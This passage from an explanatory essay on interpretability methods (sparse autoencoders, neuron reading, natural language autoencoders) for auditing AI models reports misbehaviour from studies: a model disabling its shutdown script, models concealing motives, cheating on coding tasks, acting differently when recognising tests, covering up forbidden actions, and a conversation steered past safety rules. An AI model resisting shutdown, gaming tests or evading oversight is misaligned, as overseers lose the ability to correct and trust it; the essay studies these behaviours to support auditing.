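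Amodei says that over 30 million features have been found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If a search of this partial list finds no dangerous feature, the model could be safe, or the dangerous feature could be missing from the list.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument. Amodei says it will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that highly value explanations. He proposed that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not ask governments to make scans compulsory, because it was not yet clear what a law should require. With disclosure, customers and regulators would know which checks a company had run, but they might still have to take its word for the results.

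## The case that features serve expert auditors, whom others then trust

People often rely on safety checks that they could not carry out themselves. Airline passengers don't read maintenance logs, and most couldn't interpret them. Some researchers think SAEs could be used in a similar way. A few specialists would use features to look for faults in a model, and regulators, hospitals and customers would act on their reports. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, everyone but the specialists would have extrinsic trust.

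Helping expert auditors requires less of SAEs than Amodei's scan does. The features don't have to cover everything in the model, and a label only has to be good enough to give an expert something to test. But outsiders then need good reason to believe the expert.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues make the main argument for using SAEs this way. They wrote after a run of disappointing results, in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts in text and at steering models. They point out that the researchers in all of these tests had chosen the concept beforehand. Where SAEs had done well, researchers had started with a dataset or a puzzling behaviour and looked for the concepts that mattered. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts but weak ones for acting on known concepts. *Position*, the version of their paper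 accepted by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps this distinction, but its title no longer advises against using SAEs on known concepts.

They offer a simple explanation for the bad results. An SAE's output can't contain more information than the activation it came from, so a probe trained on the original activation has at least as much information. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a prompt works well for steering a model to, for example, mention the Golden Gate Bridge. But neither probing nor prompting helps a researcher who has no concept to start from. With an SAE, she can rank thousands of ready-made features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour and read the labels of the top few.

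In one of their examples, researchers compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few people would have thought to test for. In another, researchers used an SAE trained on news headlines to form hypotheses about what makes readers click. These hypotheses held up in statistical tests more often than those from other methods, including asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five people wrote that study and the position paper, so it is not independent support.

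Features can also be useful for discovery even when they make too many errors to serve as alarms. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications, and an auditor ranks an SAE's features by how well they predict rejection. One feature near the top is labelled "gap in employment", but it is active on only 600 of 1,000 applications that mention a gap. It would miss 400 cases if used as an alarm, but it is good enough as a lead because the auditor can add a gap to some applications, remove it from others, and see whether the decisions change. That test doesn't use the SAE, so it will expose a wrong label.

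The ranking will also produce false leads. If the SAE has 100,000 features and one in a thousand would pass the auditor's threshold by chance, about 100 will seem to predict rejection when they don't. Testing them on new applications will rule most of them out. But as with Amodei's scan, finding nothing proves little, because the SAE may lack the feature that matters.

Peng and colleagues recommend audits of this kind but do not report carrying one out. Studies of hiring by language models have mostly tested for the influence of race and gender, which researchers already suspected. SAEs might find influences that nobody had thought to test for.

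In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's research at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda draws much the same conclusion from experience. The team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and found them "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but probes and simple steering vectors worked better once the concept was known. An auditor who took this view would use an SAE to find a problem and then a probe to watch for it.

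### A planted fault and an unplanned one

A direct way to test whether auditors can discover unknown problems is to hide one in a model and see if they find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 in the auditing game that Amodei cites, but the successes he reports don't show that the teams needed SAEs. A team that can search the training data or question the model at length might find the flaw without using features. To measure what SAEs add, the organisers would have to compare teams with and without access to features, giving them the same time and otherwise the same materials.

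*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to explain an unintended fault. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they asked a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

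To find out why, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and narrowed the features down in stages:

1. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 to see which ones caused malicious answers, at strengths that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
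3. This left ten features. Steering the fine-tuned models away from any of the ten also made them less malicious.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, and labelled them.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers labelled it "toxic persona". Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it, who also behave badly on other subjects.

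This is a good example of discovery because the researchers did not have to guess that villains and sarcasm were involved. They say that SAEs were a faster way to find this out than simpler methods, though they didn't run a controlled comparison. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a post for a wider public, calls steering a "blunt instrument" that sometimes makes answers incoherent. Steering nearly removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal advice.

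The most useful finding for an auditor came from models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but the models gave no malicious answers to the test questions until 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that such models had become more deceptive.

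Wang and colleagues propose using features as an early warning system. It isn't clear how often such a system would give false alarms. The models with 5 per cent bad data passed the misalignment test, and the malicious answers came from other models with more bad data. One feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but the researchers had used some of those models to find it.

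The researchers list further reasons for caution: they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could easily grade it, and only a short period of fine-tuning separated the two versions. So they repeated the first stage using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal malice. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, and an auditor could read 100 labels in an afternoon. But the second stage, steering, only works if the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, and the researchers did not know how to avoid that requirement.

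The repair needed no features. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its malicious answers down to about zero.

### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognise its tests?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that it was being tested. In 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit wrongdoing, it wrote this more than 80 per cent of the time, and it never did the wrong thing. The scores could not show whether it would have behaved as well if it had not recognized the tests.

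Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report on the model, describes how researchers used an SAE to compare an early version from the last phase of training with the finished model. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most on the 100 scenarios and on a set of tests about sabotaging research. It ranked third on a set about financial crime and fifth on one about blackmail. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise.

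Reading such a ranking takes judgement. Many of the other features in the top ten for the 100 scenarios were about fragments of words, JavaScript code and the colons in data files. The researchers picked four features that seemed to concern artificial situations and replaced the automatic labels with their own. Because Anthropic published the rankings, readers can at least see which features the researchers passed over.

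They then suppressed these four features and six similar ones in the finished model, along with four contrast vectors, which don't need an SAE. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model remark on tests less often. The model did the wrong thing in 8 or 9 scenarios when the team suppressed the most effective directions, and in 0 to 5 with most of the others. It did nothing wrong when they suppressed ten random features at the same strength, so the size of the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

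The "fake or suspicious content" feature stood out in a second experiment, which used longer scenarios. In one, the model manages a mine and learns that toxic water is reaching villages downstream. Normally it said that this looked like a test and refused to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production and called the harm to the villagers a "manageable trade-off".

Other results were weaker. On 50 tests about sabotaging research, suppression produced only one or a few bad actions, and on financial crime it produced none. Without steering, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting when the model would misbehave. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even with the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 of the 100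 scenarios. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that steering might have damaged the model's reasoning, or that the directions might not separate recognising a test from behaving ethically.

Nanda admires the study but credits contrast vectors, and says that more ambitious attempts at reverse engineering didn't help. The researchers also already knew that the model talked about tests. The SAE added evidence that something related had grown stronger inside the model during training, and it identified a specific feature that mattered. This is a smaller achievement than finding a problem nobody suspected, but the information would still be useful to an auditor.

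The same comparison found no growing features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight", though a customer might find this the most reassuring result in the card.

### Audits in 2026

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in its assessments. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the researchers who assessed Claude Opus 4.6 compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers calculated which ones most influenced the output.

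Models still recognise tests at least as easily as before. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. This makes test scores harder to interpret and evidence from inside a model more valuable.

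However, using SAEs on long conversations is laborious. If an ordinary SAE has 128 features active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens gives an auditor 128,000 feature strengths to look through, and many of them only concern grammar or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the pile. They average the activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model,

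x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and train the SAE to rebuild the average. The auditor then has 128 features to read, however long the message is. Details that vary from word to word largely cancel out, while the topic, tone and purpose of the message remain.

The test used a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, but the correct answer is 88. An ordinary SAE had active features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

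In two further tests on 2,000 messages, with a language model as the judge, turn-averaged features summarised messages better than ordinary ones but lost detail. When asked which of two lists of feature labels described a message more completely, the model chose the turn-averaged list about 80 per cent of the time. When it had to use the labels to pick the right message from ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones.

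The lost detail could matter in an audit. Suppose a model lies in one short phrase of a long answer, and a direction for deception has a strength of 10 on 5 tokens out of 1,000. Its average strength is 0.05, while a direction for cheerful tone with a strength of 1 on every token averages 1, twenty times as much. An auditor could use turn-averaged features to choose which conversations to examine, and ordinary features to read those conversations closely.

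Der and colleagues also traced influences through a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing requests to complying and finally to repeating itself. Turn-averaged features gave a sensible chain from nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers, through attempts to override the safety rules, to repetitive text. Ordinary features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format. But the researchers assembled the more readable chain by hand from a graph of about 1,300 features. It may also be a less accurate account of what the model did, because in experiments on 300 other conversations, the influences calculated for turn-averaged features matched the measured effects less closely than those for ordinary features.

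### What an outsider would need

A regulator who accepts an auditor's interpretation of features also accepts any mistakes in it. Before relying on that interpretation, she would want to know whether anyone outside the company could check it, whether others had got the same result, how often such audits fail, and who paid for the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models private, so outsiders can't record activations or repeat the steering without the company's help. They can study open models such as Gemma 3, for which Google has released SAEs, but the results can't confirm a claim about Claude. Outside organisations do test Claude models. Fortune (2025) mentions two that evaluated Sonnet 4.5, and Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR, a research group,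 has also reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk assessments. Behavioural tests can show that a model is dangerous, but checking what a feature means requires access to the model's activations.

The best outside replication of the persona-feature findings is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a University of Bonn study of four open models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters. Steering with single features made up to 62 per cent of a normal model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. So the explanation holds in models other than GPT-4o and in tests run outside OpenAI. OpenAI is still the only source for its measurements in GPT-4o, including the early warning at 5 per cent bad data.

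Even with access, retraining an SAE could produce different features. Good performance doesn't rule this out, since an SAE's functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It is therefore better to replicate an auditor's conclusion than her list of features. The Sonnet 4.5 study partly did this, because contrast vectors and SAE features supported the same conclusion.

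Both companies disclose a good deal about what went wrong or remained uncertain. Anthropic says its researchers chose steering strengths ad hoc, and Wang and colleagues explain why their case was easy. Neither company gives a miss rate, the share of real faults that such an audit would fail to find, and without one it is hard to know how far to trust a clean report. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 90 per cent of faults, about 1 per cent of the models they pass are faulty (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If they find only 30 per cent, the figure is about 7 per cent (0.07 ÷ 0.97), not much below the 10 per cent expected with no audit. Companies could estimate miss rates by running many auditing games with different kinds of fault and publishing the failures.

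The case is weakest on independence. In both the persona study and the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, the company that made the model also trained the SAE, chose which features to discuss and decided what to publish. This doesn't make the findings false. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic warns that it may be underrating the risk from its own model, and a company has little reason to invent such a warning, but a report that finds no problems deserves more suspicion. Anthropic recommends making audits of model internals a standard part of pre-release safety testing. If only the developer can carry them out, regulators will still have to rely on the developer's account, as they do now. Outsiders have begun to examine the published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable system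 cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but doesn't test the models themselves.

Most people will hear of an audit only at second or third hand. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* kept the important qualification that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. Public accounts of the persona study lost more detail. Its technical paper calls the main feature "toxic persona", after the texts that activate it, while OpenAI's public post calls it "misaligned persona", a label that already states the conclusion. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that OpenAI developed methods to "detect, control, and reverse" the harmful behaviour, but doesn't mention that the researchers knew what they were looking for.

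## The case for reading models by other means

An auditor who reads SAE features sees a model through a second network, which reconstructs each activation only partly and can learn different features when retrained. Some researchers still want to study models' internals but rely less on SAEs, and they disagree about what to use instead. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks people can read the model's own neurons. A team at Anthropic has trained language models to describe activations in sentences. The interpretability groups at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now spend less effort on explaining whole models and more on particular safety problems.

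### Are neurons readable after all?

Superposition is the main reason for training SAEs. If a neuron's meanings are an arbitrary mixture, researchers have to separate them before they can study the model. Cammarata (2026), a former OpenAI researcher who helped propose superposition, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly.

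He thinks most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron learns one thing, then related things, then things related to those. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the model's design to help its deep layers learn, kept its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks rely on superposition, a neuron for cars should start to respond to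 something unrelated as well. Instead, the small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition did occur in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built, so the dispute is about how much occurs in real ones.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. After looking at the pictures again, he decided that it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new label is better than "cats and cars" because it also covers pool tables.

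In *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a harder case. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words.

### What the 90 per cent figure counts

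From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent.

A neuron in this model can output a positive or negative number, and a pole is presumably one of those two sides. Counting poles makes the model look tidier than counting neurons would. For example, a neuron that goes strongly positive on recipes and strongly negative on court judgments has two unrelated functions, but each of its poles has only one. If 90 per cent of poles have one function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one function on each pole, and those two functions may still be unrelated.

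The figure also depends on which activations count. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. One that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will therefore see one subject and miss the related ones. The result also depends on how "strong" is defined. On a million tokens, the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations gives 10,000 examples, however weak the last ones are, while a cutoff at half the maximum might give 50. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97 per cent of neurons in small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the single score a rough pointer, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

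A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. That figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and Mowshowitz warns against comparing it directly with the 90 per cent figure. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and judging what counts as one meaning adds more uncertainty than that.

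A determined person can find a pattern in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic essay by Dean Ball, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, all of which Italy produces. Ball uses the example to show that a seemingly random list can have a hidden order, but people could also invent an order that the model doesn't use.

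To show how standard statistics can mislead, neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

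The same check would help with Cammarata's estimate. Suppose his auditors also tried to label random collections of texts and found "one main job" in 60 per cent of them. If p is the true share of poles with one job, the auditors would report p + 0.6(1 − p). For that to equal the reported 90 per cent, p must be 75 per cent. If they found "one main job" in 80 per cent of the random collections, p would be only 50 per cent.

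Neel Nanda's objection would apply even if every neuron's label were correct. He told the newspaper that people may understand some of what a neuron does, but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons.

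Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, as a crossword does, because each neuron researchers understand narrows the possible explanations of the others. A whole network might therefore be easier to understand than one part of it. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative. Reactions to the essay have varied. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff from other fields celebrating it while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao of the GPT-4 SAE study, called it "fine".

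Cammarata has promised a companion paper with more on larger models, including Kimi K3. To meet the objections, the paper would need a threshold and a definition of "one job" fixed before the audit starts, tests of the labels on new text that include weak activations, and a control with random collections or random networks. Addressing Nanda's worry would be harder, because it would require using the labels to predict what groups of neurons do together and measuring how much of the model's behaviour those predictions miss.

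### Describing an activation in a sentence

Even a correctly labelled neuron gives a doctor or a regulator only a word or a phrase. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces several sentences about each activation. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to rebuild an activation from something readable, but it uses text instead of a list of features.

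It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a text z about it, without seeing the passage that the activation came from. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces a guess ĥ at the original activation. Training lowers the error

||h − ĥ||².

In a simplified case, let h be (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer writes "a poem about an animal", and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), for a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. On another try, the verbalizer writes "a poem about to end with 'rabbit'", and the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.7), for an error of 0.01. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts like the second. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct h more accurately from the verbalizer's texts.

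This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some pairs began producing garbled text that still carried the information. So the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The autoencoders explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training. To check whether the models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

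The method has already helped find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's texts described the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

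In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph built from SAE features. The graph showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question. The NLA's texts supplied the hypothesis and SAE features helped to test it, which is roughly the reverse of the role that Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs.

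### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared investigators with and without an NLA, using AI agents in place of human teams. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, taken from an earlier auditing game at Anthropic. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The preferences included putting chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal its reasons.

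An agent succeeded only if it discovered that the target model knew it was exploiting errors in how reward models score answers; listing odd habits was not enough. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, ran the NLA on that reply and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The technology site Noqta, summarising Anthropic's results, reports that agents with the NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and agents with other tools under 3 per cent. None of these agents could search the target model's training data, which earlier successes had depended on.

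SAEs did not reliably help. They gave the agents features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents about the invented study, but here the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text only. The NLA also started as a copy of the target, which gave it the advantage of some of the target's knowledge. That advantage is fair in practice, since a company could do the same with its own models, but the general text alone didn't produce the result.

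Two other details make the result less secure. The researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The outcome also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the target's individual habits but not reward models.

A single run finds the motive only 15 per cent of the time, so running more agents should help. If the runs were independent, at least one of ten would find it about 80 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). But they aren't fully independent, because if a fault never appears in the NLA's output, every agent that relies on the NLA may miss it.

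### Invented details

The verbalizer's output often contains fabrications. For a passage about Korean historical records, the output included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general subject were more often true than specific ones, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They therefore looked for themes repeated across the outputs. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it.

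The researchers could directly check the NLA's statements about the passage by comparing them with the passage itself. They had no such check for statements about what the model was thinking, so they tested whether those statements changed when they should. The NLA's texts mentioned being tested more often on real tests than on ordinary conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. On the blackmail test, however, this measure detected suspicion less often than Claude voiced it openly. This may partly be because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even tokens next to an open remark about being tested could produce texts that didn't mention it.

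Editing an NLA's description gives more direct evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and turned the difference between the two descriptions into a steering direction. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the description had captured something that influenced the rhyme, though not the whole plan.

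The amount of compute the verbalizer needs limits who could use it. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation takes 5 million tokens. Running an SAE on every token takes much less compute.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a smaller error allowed people to do. The team learned far more from practical tasks on which simpler methods outperformed SAEs.

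The team has therefore given up the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. It now picks a safety problem, finds a task on which success or failure is clear, and tries the simplest methods first. Its reasons go beyond SAEs and include models' ability to compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, which most existing techniques handle poorly. These models also show behaviour worth investigating that earlier ones lacked, such as recognising tests. In a 2025 interview, Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

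Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority, it always complied. The investigation needed no access to the model's internals. Nanda and colleagues no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

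Anthropic's team has also turned to more immediate problems, but one of its reasons supports studying models' internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) is concerned that models' written reasoning will become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the method that worked on Gemini will work less often, and investigators will need to rely more on the model's internals.

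The team used to try to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts work together. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides the worry about written reasoning, Lindsey points to recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. People want to know what the model was "thinking", and someone has to explain it to the public. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning activations into text has gone better. Monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are now based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

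Neither company has dropped SAEs. Two of the DeepMind post's authors also led Gemma Scope 2, and the turn-averaged SAEs of Der and colleagues appeared in Anthropic's research updates in June 2026.

Some researchers think the change gives up too much. In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argues that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another answers that most progress comes from small practical steps. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, says the outcome was entirely foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that researchers who are judged on practical tasks will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Nanda and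 colleagues accept that people can fit their methods too closely to a task, and recommend regularly asking whether the task is still a good proxy for the real goal.

### Easier to read, but easier to check?

Anthropic says its interpretability research aims to understand models "so that we can better trust the models we build", where "we" means the developer. A hospital or a patient would need to know which of these methods gives them something they can check themselves.

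Suppose an NLA ran on the hospital's referral model and produced this explanation: "The letter describes an elderly patient with worsening heart failure, and the model is leaning towards urgent because of the swollen ankles." A doctor could understand this at once, unlike a list of 128 features. She could also check part of it, because the explanation is wrong if the letter doesn't mention ankles. Even if it does, the model may have classified the case as urgent for another reason, and the explanation may only be a good guess based on general knowledge about heart failure.

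A feature list is harder to read than a verbalizer's account, but some of it is easier to verify. The same SAE always gives the same feature strengths for the same activation, and anyone with access to the model and the SAE can look up other texts on which a feature is active. The verbalizer generates its words partly at random, so a second run can give a different account, and nobody can trace a phrase back to a particular part of the activation. Neurons have a further advantage over features because they are part of the model itself. Two auditors of the same open model therefore examine the same neurons, even if they disagree about the labels.

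One useful check on a sentence the verbalizer writes would be to give it an activation from another patient's letter. If the doctor finds the new account just as convincing for her own patient, her confidence comes from the writing and not the activation. This control requires access to the model, but a hospital could ask the supplier to run it and publish the results.

DeepMind's approach requires the least reading from non-specialists and perhaps lets them check the most for themselves. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour predicted that one clear instruction would stop it from disabling the script, and a customer could test that by typing the instruction. Deleting the mention of swollen ankles from the letter would be the same kind of test.

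## The case that trust should rest on testing, accountability or simpler models

Some critics think stakeholders' trust should rest on something that doesn't require reading a model's internals, but they disagree about what. One option is testing, such as a customer typing one clear instruction into Gemini. Cynthia Rudin would use simpler models, while Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott would study behaviour and broad patterns. Others would rely on expert certification, or on the conduct of the people who build and run the system.

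### Models that need no explaining

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment should start with a model that people can follow directly. An explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates it. Unless the imitation is perfect, in which case nobody would need the original, it will sometimes be wrong, and the user can't tell when.

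Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) retell one of her examples in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. A program had to explain why an image classifier might label a photograph of a dog "husky" and why it might label the same photograph "flute". It gave almost the same explanation for both labels, and an explanation that fits the wrong answer as well as the right one is no reason to accept either.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are always more accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A 22-year-old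 woman with two offences on her record can see that her age and record led to the prediction, and she can object to the use of her age if she thinks it unfair. If one of the offences was somebody else's, correcting the record changes the prediction to no arrest.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data in tables, where each column already means something to a person, unlike the text of a referral letter. Nobody has built a model that people can easily follow and that also writes, translates or summarises as well as a large language model. Even in Bricken and colleagues' very sparse models, the neurons were still polysemantic. For open-ended language tasks with high stakes, Rudin's advice would probably mean leaving the decision to a person.

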